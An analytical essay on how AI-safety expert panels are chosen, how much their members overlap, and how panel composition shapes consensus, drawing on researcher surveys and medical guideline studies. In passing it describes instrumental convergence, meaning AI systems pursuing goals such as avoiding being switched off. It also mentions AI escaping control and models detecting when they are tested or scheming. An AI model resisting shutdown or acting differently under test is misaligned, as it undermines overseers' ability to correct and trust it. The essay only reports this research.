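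The conveners of these meetings brought together scientists from rival countries who already shared a view of the danger from AI. The statements are therefore weak evidence of what scientists in general believe. They show that worried scientists in China and the United States want similar things, but not how many of their colleagues are worried. The meetings are still impressive as diplomacy, because American and Chinese scientists agreed on concrete requests while their governments were restricting each other's access to technology.

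The Singapore committee has a similar mix, and by 2026 it included all four conveners of the dialogues. Its Chinese and American members might well disagree about export controls, but most of its best-known members had agreed since 2023 that AI could escape human control. A reader who sees Tsinghua and Berkeley listed together may therefore overestimate how much the members argued over that risk.

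### What other AI researchers believe

Surveys offer a rough picture of the wider field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), one of the largest, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted responded, so the results could be skewed if worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than others.

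The researchers asked about extinction in several ways, each put to a different random part of the sample:

| Question: how likely is it that ... | Median answer |
|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment? | 5% |
| humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 10% |
| future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% |

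The second answer is inconsistent with the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents were probably giving rough impressions, and the mention of losing control may have brought a vivid story to mind. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. Still, depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, which is a lot of people for an outcome this bad.

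About 68% of the same researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5% or more. The researchers also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, so they might answer differently today.

Going by these figures, a large minority of AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, so the Singapore committees were not unusual in doing so. Eight people picked at random from the survey's respondents would probably have included three or four who put the risk at 10% or higher. The committee members differed in that nearly all of them had campaigned about it, whereas someone who ticks "10%" in an anonymous survey may never mention the subject in public. The table of signatures and the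 survey therefore measure different things, and the gap between seven in eight and 38% to 51% doesn't show exactly how far the committee was from the field.

The difference is clearer on policy. In the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70% of those who answered the question opposed halting research on human-level AI until full safety and control mechanisms exist. The superintelligence statement is about more powerful systems, so a respondent could oppose the halt and still sign it. Even so, the five members of the 2026 Singapore committee who backed that statement take a position many of their colleagues would probably reject. The Singapore documents don't recommend a ban, which was outside their scope because they were restricted to technical research.

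Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on arguments for and against worrying about AI, and on their knowledge of ideas from safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

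Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, a basic idea in AI safety. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. The experts who were least worried also tended to know the least about such ideas.

Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. That may be right, since learning the arguments could make people worried. But it could also be that people who find the subject silly see no reason to learn its vocabulary. LeCun and Narayanan know the arguments well and remain unconvinced, so knowing them doesn't always persuade people. With 111 respondents, the study can't separate these explanations. Under either one, an organiser who looks for people familiar with AI safety research will tend to find worried people,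 even without asking candidates about extinction.

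## How far do the panels consist of the same people?

Yoshua Bengio is the only person with a role in all three projects. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat on the Singapore committee in both years and co-chairs the UN panel. Another 21 people have roles in two of the three. Most of them have roles in the safety report and the Singapore project. Between a third and a half of Singapore's committee members and writing coordinators have also worked on the safety report. Only six of the UN panel's 40 members have roles in the other projects.

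### Twenty-two people with more than one role

The table covers both full editions of the safety report, both Singapore documents and the UN panel. It leaves out reviewers and secretariat staff, except for Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The names for the first full edition come from the list the UK government published with it in January 2025. Some names are common, but when a name appears on more than one list, the employer usually matches too. For example, both projects list Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

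| Person | Safety report | Singapore | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, both editions | Committee, both years | Co-chair |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser, both | Committee, both | |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Senior adviser, both | Committee, both | |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser, 2025 | Committee, both | |
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser, both | Committee, 2026 | |
| Stephen Casper | Writer, both | Writing coordinator, both | |
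| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead, 2025; adviser to the chair, 2026 | Writing coordinator, both | |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer, both | Contributor, 2025; writing coordinator, 2026 | |
| Stephen Clare | Lead writer, 2026 | Contributor, 2026 | |
| Ben Bucknall | Chapter lead, 2026 | Contributor, 2026 | |
| Malcolm Murray | Chapter lead, 2026 | Contributor, 2026 | |
| David Dalrymple | Senior adviser, 2025 | Contributor, 2025 | |
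| Shayne Longpre | Writer, 2025 | Contributor, 2025 | |
| Julian Michael | Writer, 2025 | Contributor, 2025 | |
| Denise Wong | Nominee (Singapore), both | Contributor, both | |
| Yi Zeng | Nominee (China), both | Contributor, 2025 | |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer, 2025 | | Member |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser, both | | Member |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser, both | | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Nominee (India), both | | Member |
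| Leslie Teo | | Contributor, 2026 | Member |
| Amandeep Gill | Nominee (UN), both | | Secretariat coordinator |

Some of these roles were much larger than others. Casper and Mindermann were two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore document. Casper also wrote for both editions of the safety report, while Mindermann led the scientific work on the first and helped to plan the second. Between the two Singapore meetings, both men worked on a shorter update to the safety report about technical safeguards, which were also the subject of the meetings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The Singapore lists give the safety report as an affiliation for Mindermann in 2025 and for Clare in 2026.

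Wong and Gill link the institutions behind the projects. Wong is a senior official at IMDA, the agency that organises the Singapore meetings, and represents Singapore on the safety report's advisory panel. Gill represents the UN on the same advisory panel and heads the UN's digital office, one of the three bodies that screened applicants for the UN panel. The UN says his secretariat doesn't direct the UN panel's scientific work.

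The next table shows the share of each group that has had a role in at least one of the other two projects, in any year.

| Group | People | Also in another project | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafting or overseeing the draft** | | | |
| Safety report 2026, writers | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| Singapore 2025, planning committee | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Singapore 2025, writing coordinators | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Singapore 2026, steering committee | 14 | 5 | 36% |
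| Singapore 2026, writing coordinators | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| UN panel, members | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| **Advising or attending** | | | |
| Safety report 2026, senior advisers | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Safety report 2026, nominees | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| Singapore 2025, other contributors | 101 | 6 | 6% |
| Singapore 2026, contributors | about 94 | 5 | about 5% |

In Singapore, the people with the most control over the text were far more likely to have worked on another project than those who only commented on it. This isn't true of the safety report. Five of its 33 current writers also worked on the Singapore text, but only Casper and Ng coordinated the writing there, and the other three were ordinary contributors. None of the 33 sits on the UN panel. Heidari, who does, wrote only for the report's earlier edition.

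### The texts build on each other

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* builds on the safety report. It takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the report and credits the report with inspiring its structure, which divides research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. Its chapter on risk assessment names the matching chapter of the safety report. In the 2026 Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues call their text an "agenda-focused complement" to the safety report, meaning that it lists the research still needed, while the safety report reviews the evidence.

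Ideas have also moved between the two projects over time. One example is societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other parts of society to cope when safeguards fail:

1. The safety report's table of contents in January 2025 has no section on it.
2. In May 2025, the first Singapore document gave it a short section.
3. The November 2025 update to the safety report called it the last of four layers of defence and promised to cover it in the next edition.
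4. The February 2026 edition has a full section on it.
5. In July 2026, the second Singapore document made it one of four main research areas.

Casper worked on all five documents and Mindermann on at least four, so the series doesn't show that support for the idea was spreading from one group of experts to another. The idea may well deserve its promotion. The 2026 Singapore document justifies it by pointing to growing numbers of incidents that prevention failed to stop, which is a reasonable argument regardless of who makes it.

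The report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less closely tied to the others. It lists the 2026 safety report twice among its 386 references and cites it for at least five statements, including the warning that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It also uses the safety report's term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

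Other references are also to work by people in the same circle. The panel cites a paper led by Casper to support its point that outside testers need deeper access to closed models. On human oversight, it cites a paper by Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee to the safety report, and Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel. Both work at CSIRO. These citations are not improper, because a panel has to cite whoever did the research.

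### How much agreement between reports is worth

Suppose three reports reach the same conclusion. Each comes from a group of ten people, and at least six members must agree with a conclusion before the group publishes it. If the groups have no members in common, 30 people took part and at least 18 of them agreed. If the only overlap is six people who sit in all three groups, 18 people took part, and the reports could reach the same conclusion even if the other 12 disagreed.

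Overlap also makes it more likely that all three groups publish the same mistake. If each expert independently has a 40% chance of being wrong about a hard question, any one group has about a 17% chance of publishing the wrong answer. With no shared members, the chance that all three groups do so is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.5%. With six shared members, it is about 5%.

The 17% is the same in both cases, so sharing members doesn't make any single report less reliable. It does make the second and third reports weaker confirmation of the first, so a minister who is reassured because three reports agree may be counting the same people three times.

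The real overlap is smaller than six in ten and varies between the projects. In 2025, six of the 12 people who served on the Singapore committee or coordinated its writing had worked on the safety report, as had eight of 21 in 2026. The Singapore text also started from the safety report, so agreement between the two is closer to one opinion than to two. The organisers never claimed otherwise, but someone who sees only two documents with different names and more than 100 experts behind each could easily miss this.

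Agreement between the UN panel and the safety report is stronger evidence. Of the panel's 40 members, 34 had no role in either of the other projects, and the UN chose them through an open call. Bengio leads both, but as the panel's co-chair he can't overrule its other members. How much the agreement shows depends mainly on whether the panel gives its own evidence for a claim. The panel cites the safety report for its claim about developers' goodwill, so the two count as one source there. For its claim about AI models that can tell when someone is testing them, it cites the original research, so its members may have judged the evidence for themselves.

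Even groups with no members in common aren't fully independent, because their members read the same papers and depend on the same data from developers. The example with three separate groups therefore assumes more independence than any real set of panels would have.

### Reasons to invite the same people again

The first reason for the overlap is continuity. People who worked on one edition know which sections drew criticism and which claims have proved wrong or outdated, and a completely new team would have to find this out again. Of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 safety report, 13 had written for the previous edition, and 23 of the 24 senior advisers had advised on it. Russell, Yao and Zhang were already listed on the interim version of May 2024 (Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*). The group was still open to new people,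 since 20 of the 2026 writers were new.

Expertise is also scarce. Few researchers specialise in topics such as how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a document on that subject would be worse without them. The UN panel may illustrate the drawback of recruiting more widely, since very few of its members specialise in safety.

Shared members also make it easier to divide up the work. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these as separate topics in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly so that the report would complement the UN panel. Bengio was not yet the panel's co-chair. Two reports on different topics are more useful to governments than two that repeat each other, but they also leave fewer topics on which one report can be checked against the other.

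These are good reasons to reuse writers and advisers, but weaker reasons to reuse members of the committees that decide what a document is about. Rare technical knowledge matters less on those committees, and a fresh view might help more. The UN had far more applicants than seats, so there is no general shortage of people willing to serve. For example, Singapore could have kept Casper and Mindermann as writers and asked people with no role in the safety report to oversee them.

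### Who already works with whom

Organisers who don't hold an open call mostly invite people they know or have heard of, so who works with whom affects who is invited. Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped these connections in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They compared AI safety, which they define as work on keeping advanced systems under control, with AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and accountability for them.

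They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and sorted them by which keywords each one contained:

| Type of paper | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

The two fields are therefore about the same size, at least at these conferences. Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors from the same category. The figure was much lower when they shuffled the labels or the links at random, so chance doesn't explain the result.

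The connections between the fields also depend on a small number of people. When the researchers removed the 200 best-connected of the 4,564 authors, the share of links within a category rose to 89.7%. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics.

The divide is probably less sharp than it looks from these numbers. In the network, 51% of authors had used keywords from both fields somewhere in their work. The study also leaves out preprints, where a lot of safety research appears, and a keyword count doesn't show whether someone has engaged with the other field.

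Roytburg and Miller didn't study invitations, but their map suggests what happens when organisers ask researchers to recommend panellists. A safety researcher who recommends three colleagues will probably name three more safety researchers, so ethics researchers will be missing even though nobody decided to exclude them. Inviting the few people who work in both fields would help, but panels can easily lose them. The safety report's 2025 writing group included Heidari, who works on fairness, Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems for bias and other harms, and Emma Strubell, known for her work on AI's energy use. None of the three wrote for the 2026 edition, possibly because its scope is narrower. The new group did gain Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has published on both ethics and catastrophic risk. Heidari is now on the UN panel, which still covers discrimination.

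## How can the choice of members change what a group agrees on?

The choice of members affects which topics a group considers, how it judges the doubtful ones and which items stay in the final text. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have put the same questions to panels with different members. Doctors who perform a procedure rate it about one point higher on a nine-point scale than family doctors do. Two guideline groups that worked from the same data agreed on nearly every treatment they both considered, but half of the topics appeared in only one of the guidelines.

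There is little comparable evidence on AI. A forecasting tournament shows that two kinds of expert can still disagree widely after months of discussion. A survey that ranks areas of AI safety research has too few respondents to compare different kinds of respondent.

### Four ways that membership matters

A few people usually write the first draft, and everyone else reacts to it. Reviewers can then correct a sentence more easily than they can change the subject, as in Singapore in 2025. Moayyedi, Marsiglio and colleagues (2019) make this point about patients' organisations in *Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development*. Many medical bodies consult these organisations only after writing a guideline, when they "can only react to what is written in front of them".

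Organisers also exclude some topics before anyone starts writing, as they did with policy research for both Singapore documents. This can leave out ideas that all the members would have accepted, and readers can't tell these from ideas the members discussed and rejected.

A topic can also be left out of a report without anyone opposing it, if no member is able to write about it. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues, 1998) describes a study in which two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians listed the situations in which a stroke patient needs to be able to communicate. The two patient groups had 52% of situations in common, while the clinicians' list had only 37% in common with the patients'. The clinicians presumably left situations out because they had never lived through them, rather than because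 they objected to including them.

Once a draft exists, an item may survive only if no member objects strongly. This gives a lot of power to whoever dislikes an item most. It also favours vague wording, because writers can often save an item by softening it. The objections raised depend on who is on the panel. Members can see when an item is deleted, but not when a topic is missing because no one proposed it.

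### When every member has to accept an item

Suppose 97% of the experts in a field would accept an item, and an organiser draws members at random, so that their answers are independent. The chance that all 14 members of a committee accept the item is 0.97^14, or about 65%. For a conference of 100, it is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If each group keeps only the items that all its members accept, then from a list of 20 such items the committee would keep about 13 on average and the conference about one.

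Nearly everyone supports each item in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from group size. A group of 100 that publishes dozens of agreed items has almost certainly used a looser rule than unanimity.

The weakest assumption here is that organisers draw members independently from the whole field. Suppose the 97% is an average across two camps. One makes up 85% of the field, and 99.9% of its members would accept the item. In the other camp, only 80% would. If all 14 committee members come from the larger camp, the chance of unanimous acceptance is about 99%. If four come from the smaller camp, it falls to about 41%, even though the field's overall opinion of the item hasn't changed.

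The calculation also treats acceptance as a yes or no that each person decides alone. In real meetings, members reword an item until the doubters can accept it, or a doubter keeps quiet because the point is minor and the meeting is almost over. Both make an item more likely to be accepted than the calculation implies, though rewording may change its meaning.

Formal surveys often keep an item despite some opposition. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) describes three surveys about surgery that kept an item in the final round if at least 70% of a group scored it between 7 and 9 out of 9 and fewer than 15% scored it between 1 and 3. On a committee of 14, three members could remove an item under this rule by scoring it between 1 and 3, even if the other 11 gave it top marks.

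### When the average score decides

Other groups keep the items whose average score reaches a cut-off. Suppose an item's supporters rate it 8 out of 10 and its sceptics rate it 4. If the cut-off is 6, the group keeps the item only if at least half its members are supporters. On a committee of 14, seven supporters bring the average to exactly 6 and six bring it to about 5.7, so replacing one of the seven supporters with a sceptic removes the item.

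The example assumes two neat camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* did find two clusters among AI experts, but opinions vary within any real camp. The choice of members matters much less when one camp is much larger than the other. If supporters hold between 70% and 90% of the seats, the mean lies between 6.8 and 7.6, so the item is kept.

Members may also exaggerate their scores. Five supporters out of 14 are too few to get the item accepted if they score honestly, but they can raise the mean to 6.1 by giving it 10 instead of 8. A median is harder to manipulate this way, although it jumps from 4 to 8 when supporters go from a minority to a majority.

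The biggest omission is discussion, which can push a group in several directions. Research that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, much of it on juries and laboratory groups, found these patterns:

- If two thirds of a jury favour one side at the start, that side is likely to win.
- In groups of mixed status, people of higher status have more influence.
- Groups whose members start out with similar views tend to become more extreme, and less so if a minority disagrees.
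- Evenly split groups tend to move towards the middle, unless the two sides form tight blocs, in which case they may move further apart.

A small majority among the people invited can therefore become a large majority in the final text. But counting the members of each camp isn't enough to predict the result, which also depends on who speaks with authority and whether each camp sticks together.

### Doctors rate their own procedures higher

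Medical panels often judge a treatment by rating it for a long list of "indications", which are detailed descriptions of types of patients, such as people with gallstones and mild pain. Each member rates how appropriate the treatment would be for each indication, from 1 to 9. The members then see the spread of the group's ratings, discuss them and rate again.

Murphy and colleagues describe three studies in which a panel of specialists and a mixed panel considered the same indications. Scott and Black compared surgeons with a mix of doctors in 1991, and Leape and colleagues did the same in 1992. In 1995, Coulter and colleagues compared chiropractors, who treat back pain by manipulating the spine, with doctors from several specialties.

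| Treatment | Specialist panel | Indications that specialists rated appropriate | Indications that the mixed panel rated appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the gallbladder | Surgeons | 29% | 13% |
| Surgery to clear the neck arteries | Surgeons | 24% | 14% |
| Spinal manipulation for low back pain | Chiropractors | 33% | 9% |

The gap runs in the same direction in all three, but its exact size is less certain. The review gives a second set of figures for the neck arteries that shows an even larger gap. The figures for spinal manipulation may cover only the indications on which each panel's members agreed.

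After discussion, the chiropractors also agreed with one another on more of the indications than the mixed panel did (63% compared with 36%). This was probably because they had similar training and similar patients, so their stronger agreement shouldn't be taken as a sign of stronger evidence. Panels from a single specialty don't always agree more, since the surgeons agreed on slightly fewer gallbladder indications than the mixed panel did.

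Each of these studies had only one panel of each type, so some of the gap could come from the particular people chosen. In 1996, Kahan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing members within mixed panels. They grouped the doctors on each panel into those who perform the procedure, those who treat related diseases and those who work in primary care. The table, also from Murphy and colleagues' review, shows the percentage of indications that each group rated appropriate.

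| Procedure | Doctors who perform it | Doctors in related fields | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the main abdominal artery | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries | 58% | 45% | 23% |
| Surgery to clear the neck arteries | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| Cataract surgery | 53% | 54% | 40% |
| Heart bypass surgery | 47% | 39% | 31% |
| Widening of the heart's arteries with a balloon | 36% | 42% | 27% |

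On average, doctors who perform a procedure rated it about one point higher than primary care doctors. On a panel of nine, replacing three primary care doctors with three who perform the procedure would therefore raise the mean rating by only about a third of a point. A shift that small changes the verdict only for indications already close to the cut-off, but a long list of indications usually includes many such cases.

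Primary care doctors also changed their ratings more than the other panelists to fit the group, so counting seats would exaggerate their influence.

The reason specialists favour their own procedures is unclear. Murphy and colleagues suggest that specialists may know the research better or may have too narrow a view of the alternatives. An organiser would want more specialists if the first explanation is right and fewer if the second is.

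Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, examined a larger set of studies, 22 comparing members within groups and 30 comparing whole groups. They confirmed that practitioners tend to favour what they do. They also found that people who have to meet performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others are. People in that position are probably the closest medical parallel to a company employee who helps judge safety measures her employer might have to adopt.

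Hutchings and Raine found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence that any characteristic other than specialty matters. They prefer panels with several specialties because such panels can take more opinions into account. Murphy and colleagues recommend similar members for finding common ground and varied members for exploring uncertainty. An organiser who wants a consensus statement therefore has a legitimate reason to choose people who think alike, but the resulting statement may not show readers how much the field agrees.

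### An experiment with 346 clinicians

A research programme in England deliberately varied the make-up of groups. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) analysed the ratings of 346 clinicians in 20 groups. Half the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and the other half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Sixteen groups met in person and four worked by post.

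The participants read 64 short scenarios about patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain. They rated four treatments from 1 to 9, saw the group's ratings and rated again. Some groups also received a review of the research, and some had to assume ideal resources instead of realistic ones.

Profession made the largest difference. In the first round, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than the mental health professionals did, after adjusting for each group's median. The gap for behavioural therapy was about 0.6 points. GPs rated antidepressants and a brief form of psychodynamic therapy about 0.3 points higher. Age and sex had smaller effects.

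Seeing the group's ratings reduced these differences but did not remove them. People moved about 0.3 points towards the group's median for every point they had been above or below it. About five of the 11 people in a typical mixed meeting were mental health professionals, so with a gap of 1.2 points, a mixed group's initial mean for cognitive behavioural therapy would be about half a point higher than that of a GP-only group.

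*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) found no significant difference in disagreement between mixed groups and groups whose members were all of one kind. In the 16 groups that met, the typical distance between a member's rating and the group's median was about the same for both. A reader therefore can't infer from the level of disagreement whether a group was mixed.

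In this experiment, wider membership brought in more opinions but made the ratings less accurate, at least for these treatments. The ratings of the 16 groups matched the research evidence in only about half of the scenarios, and the GP-only groups matched it more often than the mixed groups. Groups that received the research review also matched the evidence more often.

Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject.

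### What happens when people see the other side's scores

In a Delphi survey, experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, so an organiser can control whose opinions each expert sees. *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings* (Campbell, 1999) used this control to separate a person's own views from the influence of the other members. Health care managers and family doctors in the UK rated 240 possible measures of the quality of primary care. The managers gave significantly higher ratings than the doctors, which fits the finding that people are harsher on standards that apply to their own work.

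Before the second round, a random half of each profession saw only their own profession's ratings, while the other half saw everyone's. Those who saw everyone's ratings changed their own under the influence of the other profession. Membership can therefore affect the result even when the members never meet, because they see each other's answers.

The three trials by Brookes and colleagues show how large such an effect can be. The researchers asked patients and health professionals what studies of bowel cancer surgery and breast reconstruction should measure, and what surgeons should tell people before surgery for oesophageal cancer. In the second round, a random half of the participants saw only their own group's scores, while the rest saw both groups' scores, shown separately.

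| Survey | Patient–professional agreement on what to keep, own group's scores shown | Agreement, both groups' scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

People changed about as many of their scores with either kind of feedback, but between 3% and 22% of the items were kept with one kind and not the other. For instance, patients with bowel cancer initially cared more than professionals about measuring whether people pass blood after surgery. In the end, 79% of the patients who saw only other patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' lower scores.

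People did not always copy the ratings they saw. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes that a surgeon removes higher than patients did, yet patients who saw this became less likely to call it essential. In about a third of the mismatches, the two sets of scores differed by less than five percentage points but fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. The subgroups had between 33 and 95 people, so chance must explain some of the rest.

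### Same data, different topics

Moayyedi and colleagues compared two guidelines on irritable bowel syndrome written by different kinds of panel. The American College of Gastroenterology used ten specialists in digestive diseases. The Canadian Association of Gastroenterology used 12 people: six such specialists, two GPs, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a patient and a methodologist. This was an almost ideal natural experiment because the same methodologist, Paul Moayyedi, prepared identical reviews of the research for both groups, which met within a week of each other, and he kept each group's discussions secret from the other.

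The Canadian and American guidelines made the same or similar recommendations on 14 of the 15 topics they both covered and differed on the other. But half of all the topics appeared in only one guideline, ten in the Canadian and five in the American.

The comparison of the Canadian and American guidelines is the strongest evidence here that scope matters. In each country a small core group chose the questions in advance, and the Canadian core group included input from psychiatry and the patient. Six of the ten topics found only in the Canadian guideline are about diagnostic tests, such as when to offer a colonoscopy. GPs often have to decide who needs a test, so their presence may have helped put these questions on the list. Other differences have nothing to do with membership. For example, each panel considered a drug that was unavailable in the other country.

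The groups' recommendations conflicted only on rifaximin, an antibiotic. The American group gave it a conditional recommendation, and the Canadian group made no recommendation either way. Both worried about its cost, its modest benefit and antibiotic resistance. Only the Canadian group heard from a patient, who pointed out that people prescribed an antibiotic would think they had an infection. The GPs found this persuasive. A review of drug trials probably wouldn't have raised that argument, but one example can't show how often patients change a verdict. Members of the Canadian group also wrote the comparison, so they were judging the value of their own approach.

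Good research probably limits how much the choice of members matters. Murphy and colleagues report a study of a Canadian conference on caesarean births, whose panel rated 32 scenarios backed by good research and 192 that weren't. After the conference, the members at least partly agreed on 97% of the scenarios with good research and 38% of those without. Because the scenarios without good research were much more common, they still made up 73 of the 104 on which the panel agreed. A consensus statement therefore doesn't show whether the research or the members' shared opinions produced it.

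Even good research has less effect on people who already hold strong views. In an experiment that the same review describes, Koehler sent reports of a made-up study of paranormal abilities to believers and to sceptical scientists. Both groups rated a report's quality higher when it supported what they already thought.

### AI specialists and superforecasters

The closest thing to these experiments in the study of AI risk is a tournament with 169 participants that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

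*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the steps:

1. Each person made their own forecasts.
2. They discussed these with people of the same type and could revise them.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts.
4. The merged groups debated, and everyone could revise their forecasts again.

Experts and superforecasters had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade others, but their forecasts stayed far apart and few people changed their minds. The two groups differed most on AI. Longterm Wiki's reference page *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, it gives 6% and 1%.

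An organiser could therefore have raised or lowered a panel's median by a factor of up to eight just by changing the mix of experts and superforecasters, without choosing anyone unqualified. As with the Singapore committees, some of the experts had probably chosen their field because they were already worried.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, recruited because they disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned half, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical half, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. This gap was much wider than in the tournament because the organisers chose people who disagreed. Weeks of structured debate produced little convergence, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study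 of the limits of such collaborations.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The same people might therefore disagree on a sentence about this century but agree on one with no date, which gives whoever writes the first draft a good deal of influence.

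*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and predictions and much less about moral values. If that's right, new evidence should eventually bring them closer, even though debate hasn't.

Some evidence has come in. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. On AI, both had expected progress to be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each had given to the results AI models actually achieved on three standard tests:

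| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts were less surprised by all three test scores. This is a reason to give their views more weight on how fast AI will improve, but it is weak evidence about who is right on extinction. Organisers still can't use track records to settle which type of person to invite.

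### A ranking of AI safety research

Participants in the tournament estimated how large a risk is, but people writing statements about research priorities have to decide what to work on first. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure. The lead author works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

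Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

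| Area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
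| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical testing generally scored well, while the theory of how machine learning works ended up near the bottom. But the order at the top is fragile. If one more person had rated the importance of the top-ranked area as 3, or "neutral", its average importance rating would have dropped to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.13, moving it from first place to a tie for fourth.

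The survey shows several of the mechanisms described at the start of this section. The researchers took their list of topics mainly from one 2024 overview of the field, then revised the list with help from about 15 experts. They deliberately left out policy and governance. They also excluded 29 of the 105 areas from the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on one of the measures. Those areas may be unimportant, or the few people who know about them may not have responded to the survey.

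The results from medicine suggest that the AI researchers may also have favoured their own work. The team invited mainly people who had published on the listed areas and encouraged them to rate only subjects they knew, so an area's score comes mostly from people who work on it or close to it. If AI researchers favour their own work as much as doctors do, by one point on a nine-point scale, that would correspond to half a point on this scale, which is the whole difference between first and fifth place. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check for this bias because the responses were anonymous.

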